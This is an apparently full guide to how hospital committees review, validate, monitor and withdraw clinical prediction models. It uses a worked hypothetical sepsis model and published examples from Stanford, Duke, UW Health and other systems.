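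The intake form for this model should name the doctor accountable for it and state that a rapid response nurse will examine each flagged patient. It should also define success, perhaps as a shorter time from the first signs of sepsis to antibiotics. Kim and colleagues found that the people affected by a model often define success differently. The vendor may count flagged patients while the finance office counts days in the hospital. Agreeing on a definition is much easier before anyone has results to defend.

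### Sorting by risk

Few hospitals can give every proposal a full review. In 2024, Stanford's data science team had enough staff to finish one assessment a month, with two in progress at any time, which implies that each took about two months. Each of FURM's three stages counted as a separate assessment.

A reviewer's checklist from CHAI (2024) rates clinical risk on a scale that medical device regulators developed for software. The scale combines how serious the patient's condition is with how much the software's output influences treatment. A sepsis alert rates high on both. The scale works less well for administrative models. It would rate a model that predicts missed appointments near the bottom, if it covered the model at all. Yet double-booking based on those predictions could make it harder for disabled patients to get care. A committee should therefore also ask whether a prediction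 could change who gets an appointment, a bed or a place in a program, and give the model a full review if it could.

When a model has a lower rating, the committee should shorten the review but still require evidence. Duke Health's fast-track form, *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024), still lists a test on past patients, a workflow diagram, a justification of the threshold and an assessment of the harm from false alarms and missed cases. For a forecast of free beds, the committee might accept a two-page version of each item and skip the ethics interviews, while the sepsis model goes through every step.

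### Local validation

The statistician should write the protocol before anyone sees a result. The protocol specifies the definition of sepsis, the admissions to include, the threshold, the subgroups and the lowest performance the committee will accept. Without a minimum set in advance, a team that hoped for 80% sensitivity and got 60% may persuade itself that 60% is enough.

Clinicians also need to read some of the records, because the diagnoses stored in a database are often wrong. Duke's form calls for a check on a small, representative group of patients. At UW Health, clinicians reviewed whether the outcome in the data was the right one for the model's intended use. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in health care, recommends that hospitals also decide how a system should handle patients whose data fall outside the conditions of the test. It suggests that the system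 abstain if it can't make a reliable prediction. For the sepsis model, that could mean showing no score until the laboratory has returned a blood count.

People interviewed by Kim and colleagues said that vendors often lacked the documents hospitals asked for or refused to share them. A vendor can keep its formula secret and still permit local validation, since the statistician needs only the model's scores for the hospital's own patients. If the vendor refuses to permit local validation, the committee should stop the review, even if the model has performed well at other hospitals. According to a summary in Duke Health's *Publications*, Michael Pencina and colleagues argue that hospitals should stop relying on external validation and instead run repeated local tests before and after deployment.

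At the made-up hospital, the statistician runs the model on a year of past admissions and finds a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 85%. The table compares these results with the vendor's and shows what might happen at two other thresholds.

| | Vendor's figures | Local, proposed threshold | Local, lower threshold | Local, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 75% | 45% |
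| Specificity | 90% | 85% | 72% | 93% |
| Alerts a year | 1,420 | 1,770 | 3,082 | 928 |
| Alerts a day | 3.9 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| Cases flagged | 480 | 360 | 450 | 270 |
| Cases missed | 120 | 240 | 150 | 330 |
| PPV | 34% | 20% | 15% | 29% |

A statistician would first check whether chance could explain the gap between 80% and 60%. With 600 cases, the 95% interval for the local sensitivity runs from about 56% to 64%, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A different threshold cannot explain the gap either, because both sensitivity and specificity are worse than the vendor's figures. Either the model separates patients with sepsis from other patients less well at this hospital, or the vendor defined sepsis differently.

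The statistician would also want to know how many of the 360 flagged patients the alert could have helped. Suppose doctors had ordered antibiotics for 200 of them before the alert. Only 160 of the 1,770 alerts, or about one in 11, could then have prompted treatment that doctors hadn't already ordered. The Michigan study of Epic's first sepsis model included a similar check, and any local validation should too.

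The protocol lists patients with limited English as a subgroup. The model flagged 45 of their 90 sepsis cases (50%) and 315 of the 510 cases among other patients (62%). The gap is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 23, so the true difference could be trivial or very large. It matters that the protocol named the group in advance, because if the statistician had compared ten unrelated subgroups, the chance of finding at least one gap this convincing where none existed would have been about 40%.

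If the hospital tested three years of records and the gap stayed the same, the interval would narrow to about 5 to 18 points. The statistician would also compare false alarms in the two groups, because a model can miss more cases in one group and still produce more false alarms in that group.

### Silent trial

In a silent trial, the model has to use whatever is in the record at that moment, rather than the collected and organized data used in a validation on past records. According to Callahan and colleagues, Stanford's reviewers want to learn whether the model takes in data and produces scores as intended, whether the data and scores resemble those from past records, and whether either changes during the trial.

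A three-month trial at the made-up hospital would cover about 2,500 admissions. Based on the validation, the committee would expect about 440 alerts, 90 of them true. If the model sends 1,200, the committee should pause the proposal until someone explains why. Duke's sepsis model for children failed by sending far more alerts than expected. Too few alerts are also a warning sign, since a laboratory feed that stops working can make every patient look healthy.

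Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), the fast-track form for the next checkpoint, lists the evidence a team might submit after this kind of testing. This includes results on live data, an assessment of missing data, another check of patient records, an updated risk analysis, training materials and a fact sheet for users. The form also includes criteria for updating or ending use of the tool, so a team has to think about how the model might fail before becoming attached to it.

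A three-month trial is too short to settle the language question. It would include only about 22 patients with both sepsis and limited English, so the interval around the gap would be about 45 points wide. A committee that sees no significant difference in such a trial should not conclude that the gap has closed.

The hospital also has to decide who may look at the scores during the trial. An analyst who sees a high score for a patient nobody is treating can hardly ignore it, but if the analyst calls the ward, the trial is no longer silent. One solution is to let analysts watch the daily number of alerts but open individual records only after patients have gone home.

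A silent trial can show whether a model's alerts would be accurate, but not whether staff would act on them or whether patients would benefit.

### Workflow and capacity

Published advice covers planning for a model more often than fitting it into daily work. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a 2024 review of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI, of which 84% addressed planning and 52% addressed clinical integration.

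At the made-up hospital, a rapid response nurse would read the validation results as 4.8 alerts a day, only one of them a true case. If each alert takes 30 minutes to answer, an average day requires almost two and a half hours of a nurse's time. If alerts arrive independently of one another, there will be nine or more on about 21 days a year. The nurse would also want to confirm that the software is limited to one alert per admission, because repeating each alert twice would bring the total to more than 14 a day.

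The deployment team should put these numbers in its staffing plan. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends that hospitals define an "alert budget" before launch, such as the expected number of alerts per clinician per shift and an acceptable ratio of alerts to actions. UW Health's principles include a similar measure, the number of patients staff must evaluate to detect one case, which is about five here.

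Lowering the threshold would flag 90 more patients with sepsis but produce 1,222 more false alarms, or about 14 for each extra case. Whether those 90 patients would benefit depends on how many alerts the staff can answer. Suppose the nurse can answer four alerts a day, takes them in order of arrival and can't carry any over to the next day. At the proposed threshold, the nurse would reach about 260 of the 360 flagged patients with sepsis. At the lower threshold, the model would flag 450, but the nurse would reach only about 210 because false alarms would take up more of the day. At the higher threshold, the nurse would reach about 250 and have far fewer false alarms to answer. A committee that looked only at sensitivity would choose the lower threshold, where the nurse would reach the fewest patients with sepsis.

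#### How Stanford simulates usefulness

Stanford's reviewers make this kind of calculation with APLUS, a free program that simulates patients moving through a clinic. Callahan and colleagues published a full example for peripheral arterial disease (PAD), a narrowing of the arteries that can lead to amputation of a leg if doctors find it late.

The team first gave each possible result a value, using clinicians' advice and an earlier study. An untreated healthy person has a value of 1, and a healthy person who takes unnecessary medicine has 0.95. A patient with moderate PAD who goes without medicine has 0.85. A patient with severe PAD has 0.68 with surgery and 0.6 without it. The team then drew two possible workflows. In one, a group of nurses reviewed each day's scores and referred patients to a specialist. In the other, doctors saw an alert during the visit and could ignore it.

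The program ran patients through both workflows and measured the benefit on a scale where treating nobody was 0% and a clinic with unlimited staff was 100%. When the specialist could see only two patients a day, having the nurses follow up more than about three added no benefit, however many the model flagged. In the doctors' workflow, the best model did better than referring everyone only if doctors read more than 40% of the alerts. If they read fewer, the specialist had room for almost everyone they referred, so the model's accuracy mattered less.

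The simulation's results depend on the team's assumptions that nurses never ignored a score, that doctors ignored alerts at random and that the specialist always made the best decision. Real doctors may instead ignore alerts for patients they consider healthy, which could make an alert more or less useful. A committee should ask the team to rerun the simulation with less favorable assumptions to see whether the recommendation changes.

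The PAD lesson about ranking is also hard to apply to sepsis. PAD develops over years, so nurses in one version of the simulation could choose the patients with the highest scores from the day's list. A nurse answering sepsis alerts can't wait until evening to compare scores.

#### Paying for the work

FURM also includes a financial projection. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that building a single model into a hospital's workflow costs more than $200,000. At Stanford, a project can go ahead without paying for itself, but the report must show how much outside support the project needs. According to Healthcare Innovation, Christopher Sharp, the health system's chief medical information officer, said in January 2026 that reviewers still examine a project's value, including benefits such as better working conditions for doctors, before work starts.

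In the PAD report, a significant share of the projected income came from tests on patients whom the model had flagged by mistake, and the reviewers warned that insurers might object. A hospital that is paid for each test could make more money from a less accurate model. The committee should therefore ask for a projection that leaves out income from false alarms.

In the same example, the first-stage simulation favored a deep learning model, but the second-stage report specifies a random forest, a different type of model, without giving a reason. A committee should have questioned this inconsistency. Reviewers at each step should confirm that they are examining the same model and version as the reviewers before them.

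### Ethics review

Stanford's ethics reviewers look at seven topics: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoiding harm and patients' autonomy. Many of their questions are practical, such as who answers for the model's performance, whether staff can switch it off and what patients should be told. The procedure that Callahan and colleagues describe includes interviews with developers, clinicians and patient representatives. For the PAD model, however, the reviewers acknowledged that they had interviewed only the people leading its design.

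Although the size of the gap is uncertain, an ethicist would point out that the model missed 45 sepsis patients with limited English in that year's records. It would have flagged about 11 of them if it had worked as well for these patients as for everyone else. Patients with limited English may also need the alert more, because they find it harder to tell a nurse that they feel worse. The model might be adding to that disadvantage. For example, if it relies on symptoms that nurses record, it will have less information when no interpreter is present.

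The ethicist would also ask what staff will do when there is no alert. The model misses 240 cases a year, 40% of the total. If nurses begin to treat the lack of an alert as a sign of safety, those patients could be worse off than before the hospital bought the model. The training materials should state the number of missed cases plainly, and nurses should keep their right to call for help without an alert.

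The committee could respond to the language gap in several ways, none of them certain to work. Some people interviewed by Kim and colleagues suggested adjusting thresholds where performance differs between groups. At this hospital, that would mean more false alarms and blood tests for patients with limited English, and lawyers would need to consider whether treating patients differently by language was legal. The vendor might offer to retrain the model. Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of methods for reducing bias. Most reported success, but none had tested the methods in real clinical settings. The committee should treat a retrained model as a new version and send it back to local validation.

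The hospital could also leave the model unchanged and have a nurse check these patients with an interpreter once every shift. This would help even if the gap turned out to be due to chance. The ethics review should stop the proposal only if the harm is serious and no change to the model or to how staff use it would prevent that harm.

### Decision and conditions

Interviewees told Kim and colleagues that organizations lacked a standard way to decide whether to adopt or abandon a model. The organizations had abandoned models that were too expensive, had failed in a pilot, didn't work with other systems or were no longer valuable.

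*AEGIS* proposes a more mechanical approach, using minimum levels of performance and comparisons against a fixed reference to sort each version of a model into approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. A test on a sepsis model produced all four decisions. Fixed minimums are useful because an executive can't get them lowered after the results arrive. But they don't measure whether a nurse has time to answer the alerts, so a model that meets every minimum should still go through the other steps.

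For the made-up sepsis model, the committee has four choices.

Approving the model for use throughout the hospital at the proposed threshold would be hard to defend. The model performs much worse than the vendor's figures indicate, the nurse may not be able to answer every alert, and nobody has explained the gap for patients with limited English.

The committee could **approve the model with conditions**, such as a six-month trial on a few wards, monthly reports, enough nursing time to answer the expected alerts and an interpreter check for patients who need one. If those wards had a fifth of the hospital's admissions, they would see only about nine patients with both sepsis and limited English during the trial, so to learn more about the gap, the hospital would have to keep running the model on other wards without showing staff the scores.

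**Test further.** Asking for more testing is useful only if the committee states what it wants to know, who will find out and by when; otherwise it is a way to avoid refusing the model. Here the committee could ask for the three-year analysis of patients with limited English and a comparison with the hospital's current methods.

The committee should refuse the model if it adds little to what staff already do, or if the hospital won't pay for the staff needed to respond to its output.

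The committee should test further, because it still doesn't know how well the hospital detects sepsis without the model. If nurses already use a simple checklist, the statistician could apply it to the same year of records in a few days. If the checklist flags 1,500 patients, 330 of them with sepsis, the model finds only 30 more cases but adds 270 alerts and the vendor's fee, and the committee should refuse it. If the checklist finds only 200 cases, the model finds 160 more, and a limited launch with conditions would be reasonable.

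A limited launch can also produce evidence. Stanford calls this stage a "loud" deployment, in which staff see the scores and act on them. Its reviewers may recommend randomly assigning patients to care with or without the model. The FURM template has spaces for the main outcome, the number of patients and the duration, and for registering the plan publicly in advance. A hospital that can't run a randomized trial should at least write down the outcome and the date it will judge the result.

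The approval must be specific enough for staff to know when they have gone beyond it. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the oversight body approve the intended use, the eligible patients, any prohibited uses, the data the model depends on, the clinical owner, the measures to monitor, the schedule of reviews, the route for reporting incidents and the procedure for updates. For the sepsis model, prohibited uses might include choosing which patients to move out of intensive care. The committee tested the model for finding sepsis on the wards, so a low score is not evidence that a patient in intensive care is ready to leave.

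A refusal should be specific too. After each stage of a FURM assessment, Stanford's reviewers meet the people who proposed the model, go through the report and answer questions. If the reviewers recommend against going ahead, they discuss what changes to the model or the workflow might lead to a different recommendation. For the sepsis model, the committee might say it would reconsider if the vendor retrained the model on the hospital's own patients and the new version found at least 75% of cases with no more than five alerts a day.

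## Monitoring, changing and withdrawing a model after approval

Suppose the extra tests at the made-up hospital go well and, after a limited launch, the committee approves the sepsis model for all wards at the proposed threshold. Patients, treatments, laboratory equipment and the surrounding software will keep changing, and any of these changes can make the model less accurate. The paper *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study of 128 model-dataset pairs, in which performance declined over time in 91%. The pairs came from several fields, so the figure does not estimate how many hospital models will decline, but it is a good reason to plan for decline before launch.

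### What must be in place on launch day

The hospital should be able to fill in every row of this table before any nurse sees an alert.

| Item | Entry for the made-up sepsis model |
|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Purpose, version, threshold, intended users, and a note that the model is not for intensive care |
| Clinical owner | A named ward physician, with a deputy |
| Technical owner | A named analyst on the hospital's own staff |
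| Measures and thresholds | Number of alerts, PPV, missed cases and time to antibiotics, each with a limit and an action |
| Review date | Six months after launch, when the approval ends unless the committee renews it |
| Route for reporting harm | The hospital's usual incident form, with a box for AI |
| Off switch | Who may use it under the charter, how it works, and how nurses will look for sepsis without the model |

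Some organizations name a third owner. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes giving each model a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. The extra owner is useful because the person who maintains the data feed may not know whether the predictions are right. One of the three should answer to the committee, or each may assume that another is monitoring the model. Joyce and colleagues add that the hospital must reassign these duties when people change jobs. A simple safeguard is to pause any model that has had no clinical owner for 30 days.

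Each threshold needs an action and a person responsible for taking it. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care specifies both in its monitoring plans, which cover whether a system is running properly, whether its output is still accurate and whether clinicians and patients still benefit. For the sepsis model, an analyst would repair a broken laboratory feed and a statistician would investigate a fall in PPV. If the alerts were accurate but no longer led to earlier antibiotics, the clinical owner would find out what was happening on the wards. Keyes and colleagues concede that monitoring is costly for hospitals with few resources, and that departments often disagree about what counts as success.

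Staff should test switching the model off before launch, preferably at night with the people who would be on duty. Switching it off may stop the alerts but leave the score in the patient's record, where doctors would continue to read it.

### A monitoring rule for the sepsis model

The committee first has to choose what to measure. IHI describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to the hospital. Its AUC met the usual standard, but when the oversight committee asked how often the high-risk flags were correct, it learned that most were wrong.

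The number of alerts is the quickest thing to check because it doesn't require waiting for a diagnosis. The sepsis model should send about 34 alerts a week. If alerts arrive independently, the weekly number will rarely fall below 17 or rise above 51 by chance. A day without alerts should happen about three times a year, but two in a row almost certainly mean that something has broken.

PPV takes longer to measure, because someone has to establish which of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model sends about 148 alerts a month, and at a PPV of 20% about 30 should be true. The standard error, which measures how much a percentage varies by chance, is the square root of 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 148, or 3.3 percentage points. A common rule in quality control is to raise an alarm when a result is more than three standard errors from the expected value, which for one month means a PPV below about 10% or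 above about 30%. Over three months, with 444 alerts, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the limits narrow to about 14% and 26%.

Now suppose the true PPV falls to 12%, so that nurses must answer eight alerts to find one case, not five.

| Period checked | Alerts | Range expected by chance | Chance of detecting a fall to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, limited launch on a fifth of admissions | 30 | 0% to 42% | None |
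| One month, all wards | 148 | 10% to 30% | About 1 in 5 |
| Three months, all wards | 444 | 14% to 26% | About 9 in 10 |

The monthly check would usually miss the fall in PPV, which the quarterly check would usually detect. During the limited launch, even a month with no true alerts would not have crossed the lower limit, so monthly reports from a few wards can reassure a committee while providing no useful information about PPV.

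Checking quarterly delays detection, but the analyst can reduce the delay by recalculating the three-month figure every month. The committee could also add a warning line at two standard errors, or about 13% for a single month. That would detect the fall in about two months out of three, but it would also give a false warning about once in five years for a model that hadn't changed. A hospital with 50 similar models would get a false warning almost every month. An analyst should therefore look at the data after each warning, and only a result outside the wider limits should go to the committee.

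Few hospitals calculate error rates like these. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. They want hospitals to use statistical tests that need few confirmed diagnoses, which would reduce the time clinicians spend reviewing records, the main burden of monitoring. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each flagged patient's record, checking a month of sepsis alerts would take about 25 hours. The hospital could instead have a computer apply its definition of sepsis to all the records and a clinician read a random sample.

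Some predictions take months to check. If a model predicts death within six months, the hospital has to wait six months to find out whether today's scores were right. Until then, the technical owner can only watch the inputs and the spread of scores for sudden changes.

### When treatment makes a good model look worse

A fall in positive predictive value (PPV) can also mean that the model is helping. Suppose that a model flags 148 patients in a month, that 30 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment, and that antibiotics prompted by the alert prevent it in 12. The records will show 18 cases and a PPV of 12% instead of 20%, just as they would if the model had become less accurate.

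*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines the same problem for a model that predicts readmission. If clinicians arrange early follow-up for patients with high scores, some of those patients stay out of the hospital, and the model seems to have been wrong about them. The bias can also make the model seem more accurate than it is. Feng and colleagues mention that emergency staff may be more willing to readmit someone the model has labeled high-risk. A sepsis model could have this second bias if the hospital's definition of sepsis counts blood cultures and antibiotics as signs of the disease, because an alert that prompts those orders would help turn a false alarm into a recorded case.

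The most reliable remedy is to leave the prediction unused for a random group of patients and track their outcomes. A clinic with a model that predicts missed appointments could ignore the score for one visit in ten, chosen at random. But few hospitals would hide sepsis alerts they believe save lives. Statisticians can instead try to correct the records for who received treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) develops a method of this kind, with a sepsis warning system as its motivating example, but cautions that adjusting by weights keeps false alarms at the stated rate only if the weights are exactly right, which is unlikely.

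When a model's positive predictive value falls, a small hospital can use a cruder check, in which a clinician reviews 30 of the apparent false alarms. The fall is probably a good sign if many of those patients had an infection that improved after doctors responded to the alert, but probably not if most had no infection.

The same feedback makes retraining risky. A 2023 simulation using 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston found that models in use could impair their own performance and that of other models (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). Retraining, the usual response to drift, could make matters worse by disrupting what the model had learned about the link between a patient's condition and the outcome (Periop Leader, 2023). If patients with low blood pressure and a fever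 now do well because the alert brings a nurse to them, a retrained model may learn that these signs are harmless. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends looking for the cause of a decline in performance before deciding whether to retrain, which makes sense for any model whose output changes treatment.

### How reports of harm reach the committee

Statistics on groups of patients can miss a serious failure that affects only one, and patients and families can't report a model they don't know about. A daughter may notice that her mother was confused all night and that no doctor came, but she cannot know that a sepsis score stayed below its threshold. Joyce and colleagues find that staff underreport too. Some don't realize that a tool is part of their work, others have had little training on it, and those who do report a problem may attribute it to something other than the model.

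According to Joyce and colleagues, when someone ticks the AI flag on Duke Health's incident form, the clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the model's clinical and technical owners join the ordinary safety review. The group looks for the root cause, and the reviewer records the event's severity, its cause, what would reduce the risk and whether it could have caused harm, so the review also covers near misses. The two owners then make the changes. Severe events are reported promptly to the leaders of the governance program.

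Complaints that don't involve safety, such as a confusing display or a suspicion of unfairness, go into a separate register. Dashboards show leaders the number of events by severity, model and location, adjusted for volume because the most heavily used model would otherwise tend to look the most dangerous.

The arrangement's main strength is that it adds almost no work for the person who files the report, but that person has to suspect a model was involved to flag it. Some health systems have governance staff or an AI specialist review every report that might involve a model. For the sepsis model, the safety office could go further and look up the score of every patient who developed sepsis without triggering an alert, whether or not anyone complained.

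At the made-up hospital, this would mean reading about 20 records a month, since the model misses 40% of roughly 50 cases. The committee accepted that rate when it approved the model, so a single missed case doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. More than 30 missed cases in a month would be more than chance is likely to explain and should be reported to the committee. The readers may also find a pattern that the total doesn't show, such as four missed patients who had all just come from surgery.

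### Declines that hospitals caught and one that researchers found later

The University of Michigan paused alerts from Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses, who were the first to notice the problem, had reported too many alerts. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the decision to the university's clinical AI governing committee. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later confirmed the high volume of alerts. Across 24 hospitals in four health systems, the number of patients fell by 35% between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, while alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

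The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But there were still more alerts than the staff could use. At the made-up hospital, a 43% rise would bring the weekly number to about 49, just inside the limits, but a monthly count would show the rise clearly. Michigan's nurses took about as long to report the problem as a monthly count would have taken to show it, so a committee should treat repeated complaints from the wards as a measurement in their own right.

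The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses a model that predicts which cancer patients may die soon and prompts their doctors to talk with them about their wishes. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that the model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic. A routine check caught the problem, but late. Ravi Parikh, who led the study that measured the decline, said the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. Because nobody complains about a prompt that never appears, this kind of failure can continue until someone measures the model's performance.

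Parikh also worked on the largest recent study of drift, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025). It examined a score that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) calculates every week for more than 5 million patients. The score ranks them by their chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days, and several VA programs use the top tenth. The study reconstructed the score's performance from stored records. The PPV for the top tenth fell from 18.3% for scores from 2016 to 14.3% for scores from 2020, which meant about 18,000 more false positives. More than half a million veterans were in that group each year, enough for anyone checking to have detected a fall of this size.

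A committee also needs to know why the PPV fell. Over the same period, the share of patients who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If the model had kept its original sensitivity and false positive rate, that change alone would have lowered the PPV to about 15%. The model was therefore almost as good as before at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk patients, but the VA was still flagging a tenth of patients although fewer were at high risk. Kolla and colleagues tried leaving out the variables that had shifted most, and the drift remained. After such a fall, a committee should consider flagging fewer patients before it pays for a new model. It should also warn anyone who uses the flag for another purpose. Some VA offices use it to track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care, and that figure becomes less reliable when more of the flagged patients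 are not at high risk.

### Approval with no follow-up

About 50 health system executives, academics and sponsors met in Los Angeles in July 2026, and weak oversight after launch came up in panel after panel. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports their view that hospitals now handle the first review well but have little to say about who checks a tool 18 months later. One leader described software that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list. The software worked, but the business case had left out its permanent training and compliance costs. These are impressions from one meeting, and people who run governance programs may overrate the part they have already built.

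Money is a large part of the explanation. A new model has a sponsor who wants it, while the upkeep of an old one competes with the IT department's other work. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, told KFF Health News that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours over eight to ten months. IHI notes that hospitals can't yet buy ready-made software that tracks performance continuously and breaks it down by patient group, so most rely on manual audits. It suggests that hospitals at least set how often each model's owners must report, which measures they report and what result triggers a formal re-evaluation. A committee that can't do this for all its models should do it for those that affect treatment and check the others yearly.

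Disappointing tools tend to stay in use when their approval has no end date. John Muir Health in California told Becker's Hospital Review that it had kept some AI pilots despite poor adoption and weak results because the vendors were still improving them (*The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*). That decision may prove right, but the committee should still ask each vendor for a date by which the improvement will show.

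### Vendor updates and models inside other software

A vendor can replace a model overnight, leaving the hospital with validation results for a version it no longer uses. Notice of an update is therefore not enough, and Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to consider whether the change calls for a new review. For the sepsis model, the technical owner could run the old and new versions on the last three months of admissions before switching. If the new version sends seven alerts a day at the old threshold when the staffing plan allows for five, the committee needs to choose a new threshold or decline the update. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends recording who approved each version and planning how to return to the previous one. The hospital should confirm that the vendor permits such a return, because some vendors may support only the latest release.

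Hospitals can harm a model's performance just as much through their own settings. Many let staff mute repeated sepsis alerts for a time to reduce interruptions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modeled the effect of muting on the second version of Epic's sepsis model at one health system, and the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, and muting hides the later alert that would have been useful. The health system had not tuned the model to its own patients, so systems that do might get better results. But muting looks like a matter of convenience, and an EHR analyst could easily switch it on without asking the committee. Any change to the threshold, the muting period or the people who receive the alert should count as a change to the model.

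Other models arrive as features that vendors switch on in software the hospital already owns. Executives at the Los Angeles meeting cited human resources, finance and purchasing systems as examples. A feature that forecasts how many nurses a ward needs can affect care as much as one that scores patients. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, argued that no health system can monitor all of these features, and that hospitals will have to choose vendors partly by how well the vendors monitor their own products.

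That would leave the vendor to judge itself, so the hospital still needs ways to find the features that matter. The hospital can ask vendors to deliver new predictive features switched off. Twice a year, an analyst can also list every EHR field that holds a score or risk category and compare the list with the model inventory. Asking ward staff which scores they look at takes an afternoon and may find some that the analyst missed.

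### Retiring a model that still works

Models are also withdrawn for reasons other than failure. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* lists better alternatives, new requirements and changes in clinical practice, along with a decline in performance that cannot be fixed.

UW Health retired its forecast of busy days in the emergency department after higher daily staffing replaced the call-in shift for an extra physician, because managers no longer had a decision for the forecast to inform. Liao and colleagues use "retirement" only for working models that are no longer necessary. They distinguish it from removal for errors or poor performance, and from "non-deployment," in which a model fails its tests before it reaches patients. By August 2022 the committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one non-deployment.

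Liao and colleagues cite the retirements as evidence that their monitoring succeeds. The retirements show that someone kept checking whether each model was still useful, which many hospitals neglect to do. They are weaker evidence that the committee would notice a model going wrong, because no model was retired for poor performance. That could mean that every model worked or that nobody detected the ones that didn't.

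To retire a model, the technical owner has to find out whether other software uses its score, remove the score from screens and reports, and stop paying the vendor. The clinical owner should ask staff whether they have come to rely on the model for anything it wasn't meant to do. For example, a ward manager might have used a forecast of busy days to schedule cleaning or training.

### Withdrawing a model that performs badly

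In 2025, Baptist Health South Florida dropped its virtual care navigator, which was meant to direct patients to a suitable level of care. Sha Edathumparampil, the health system's chief digital and information officer, told Becker's Hospital Review that in 90% of cases the tool had suggested urgent or emergency care when more suitable options were available. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, so it could have sent up to 90 people a month to more intensive care than they needed, with the bills and waiting that involves.

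The brief published account omits how long the tool had been running, whether an oversight committee took part in the decision and whether any patient was harmed. Low use would have been a reason to drop the tool even if its advice had been good, so the case doesn't prove that poor performance alone would have been enough. Hospitals rarely publicize their failures, and most of the other products in the same article were dropped for reasons such as privacy or difficult installation.

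The Digital Medicine Society's advice on monitoring sets out a sequence of pausing a model, recalibrating it and, if that fails, ending its use. The pause should come first because it protects patients while the owners look for the cause of the problem. Recalibration adjusts predicted risks to match current outcome rates. It can help a model that still ranks patients correctly, but would do little for one that has lost a source of data or was built to answer the wrong question. The committee should set a deadline for the owners to show that the repair has worked, and should see new local results before anyone restarts the model.

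Withdrawing a model also creates duties for the hospital that retiring one does not. Staff need to know the same day that the alerts have stopped and what to do instead, or they may assume that no alert means a patient is well. Someone should work out when the model began to fail and which patients the failure affected. At Penn, for example, that could have meant sending doctors a list of the patients for whom the prompt never appeared, so that those still alive could have the conversation. The hospital should also tell the vendor about the failure, since other hospitals may be running the same version. The model's entry should stay in the inventory with the reason for its withdrawal, in case another department proposes to buy it again.

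## What committees at named health systems have done

Hospitals rarely publish what their oversight committees decide. A 2026 systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, found 19 frameworks for governing AI, but only six of the documents describing them came from primary studies. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) also describes empirical implementations as rare. Among the few health systems that publish figures, UW Health counts launches and removals, Duke counts the models it manages, and Stanford counts assessments, so their totals can't be used to rank the committees.

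### UW Health

By August 2022, UW Health's committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. The applications included models for sepsis, clinical deterioration, falls, opioid misuse, emergency department crowding and signs of COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Deployments outnumber applications, apparently because the committee counted a new version of a model as another deployment when it replaced an old one.

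The decision not to deploy shows that the committee can stop a model. One negative decision out of 11 is 9%, but that figure may understate how often the committee refuses new proposals. The committee discusses each proposal before it appoints a subcommittee, and the published total may leave out ideas that it turned away at that stage. Some of the models also predated the committee and came under its oversight through a shorter process, and the committee would have found it harder to refuse a model that staff already relied on.

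Liao and colleagues, who helped to run the program, describe all 13 outcomes as successful. It is fair to call stopping a bad model in time a success, but they don't identify the model or say how badly it performed, so another hospital considering a similar product can't learn from the decision.

### Duke

Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) reported in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* that Duke was managing 52 models, less than two years after its committee began adding models to its portfolio in January 2021. This is good evidence that staff were registering their models, which many hospitals struggle to achieve.

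*How to Balance AI Adoption with Governance* (Wicklund, 2025) gives the latest published figure, roughly 80 AI products in which Duke was investing in April 2025. The difference between 52 and 80 is a poor measure of how many predictive models Duke has added, because the two figures count different things. The 80 products included a scribe used by more than 1,200 clinicians, which is not a predictive model. Duke's register includes formulas and rules that clinicians have agreed on, as Duke AI Health explains, and nobody would call most of those AI products.

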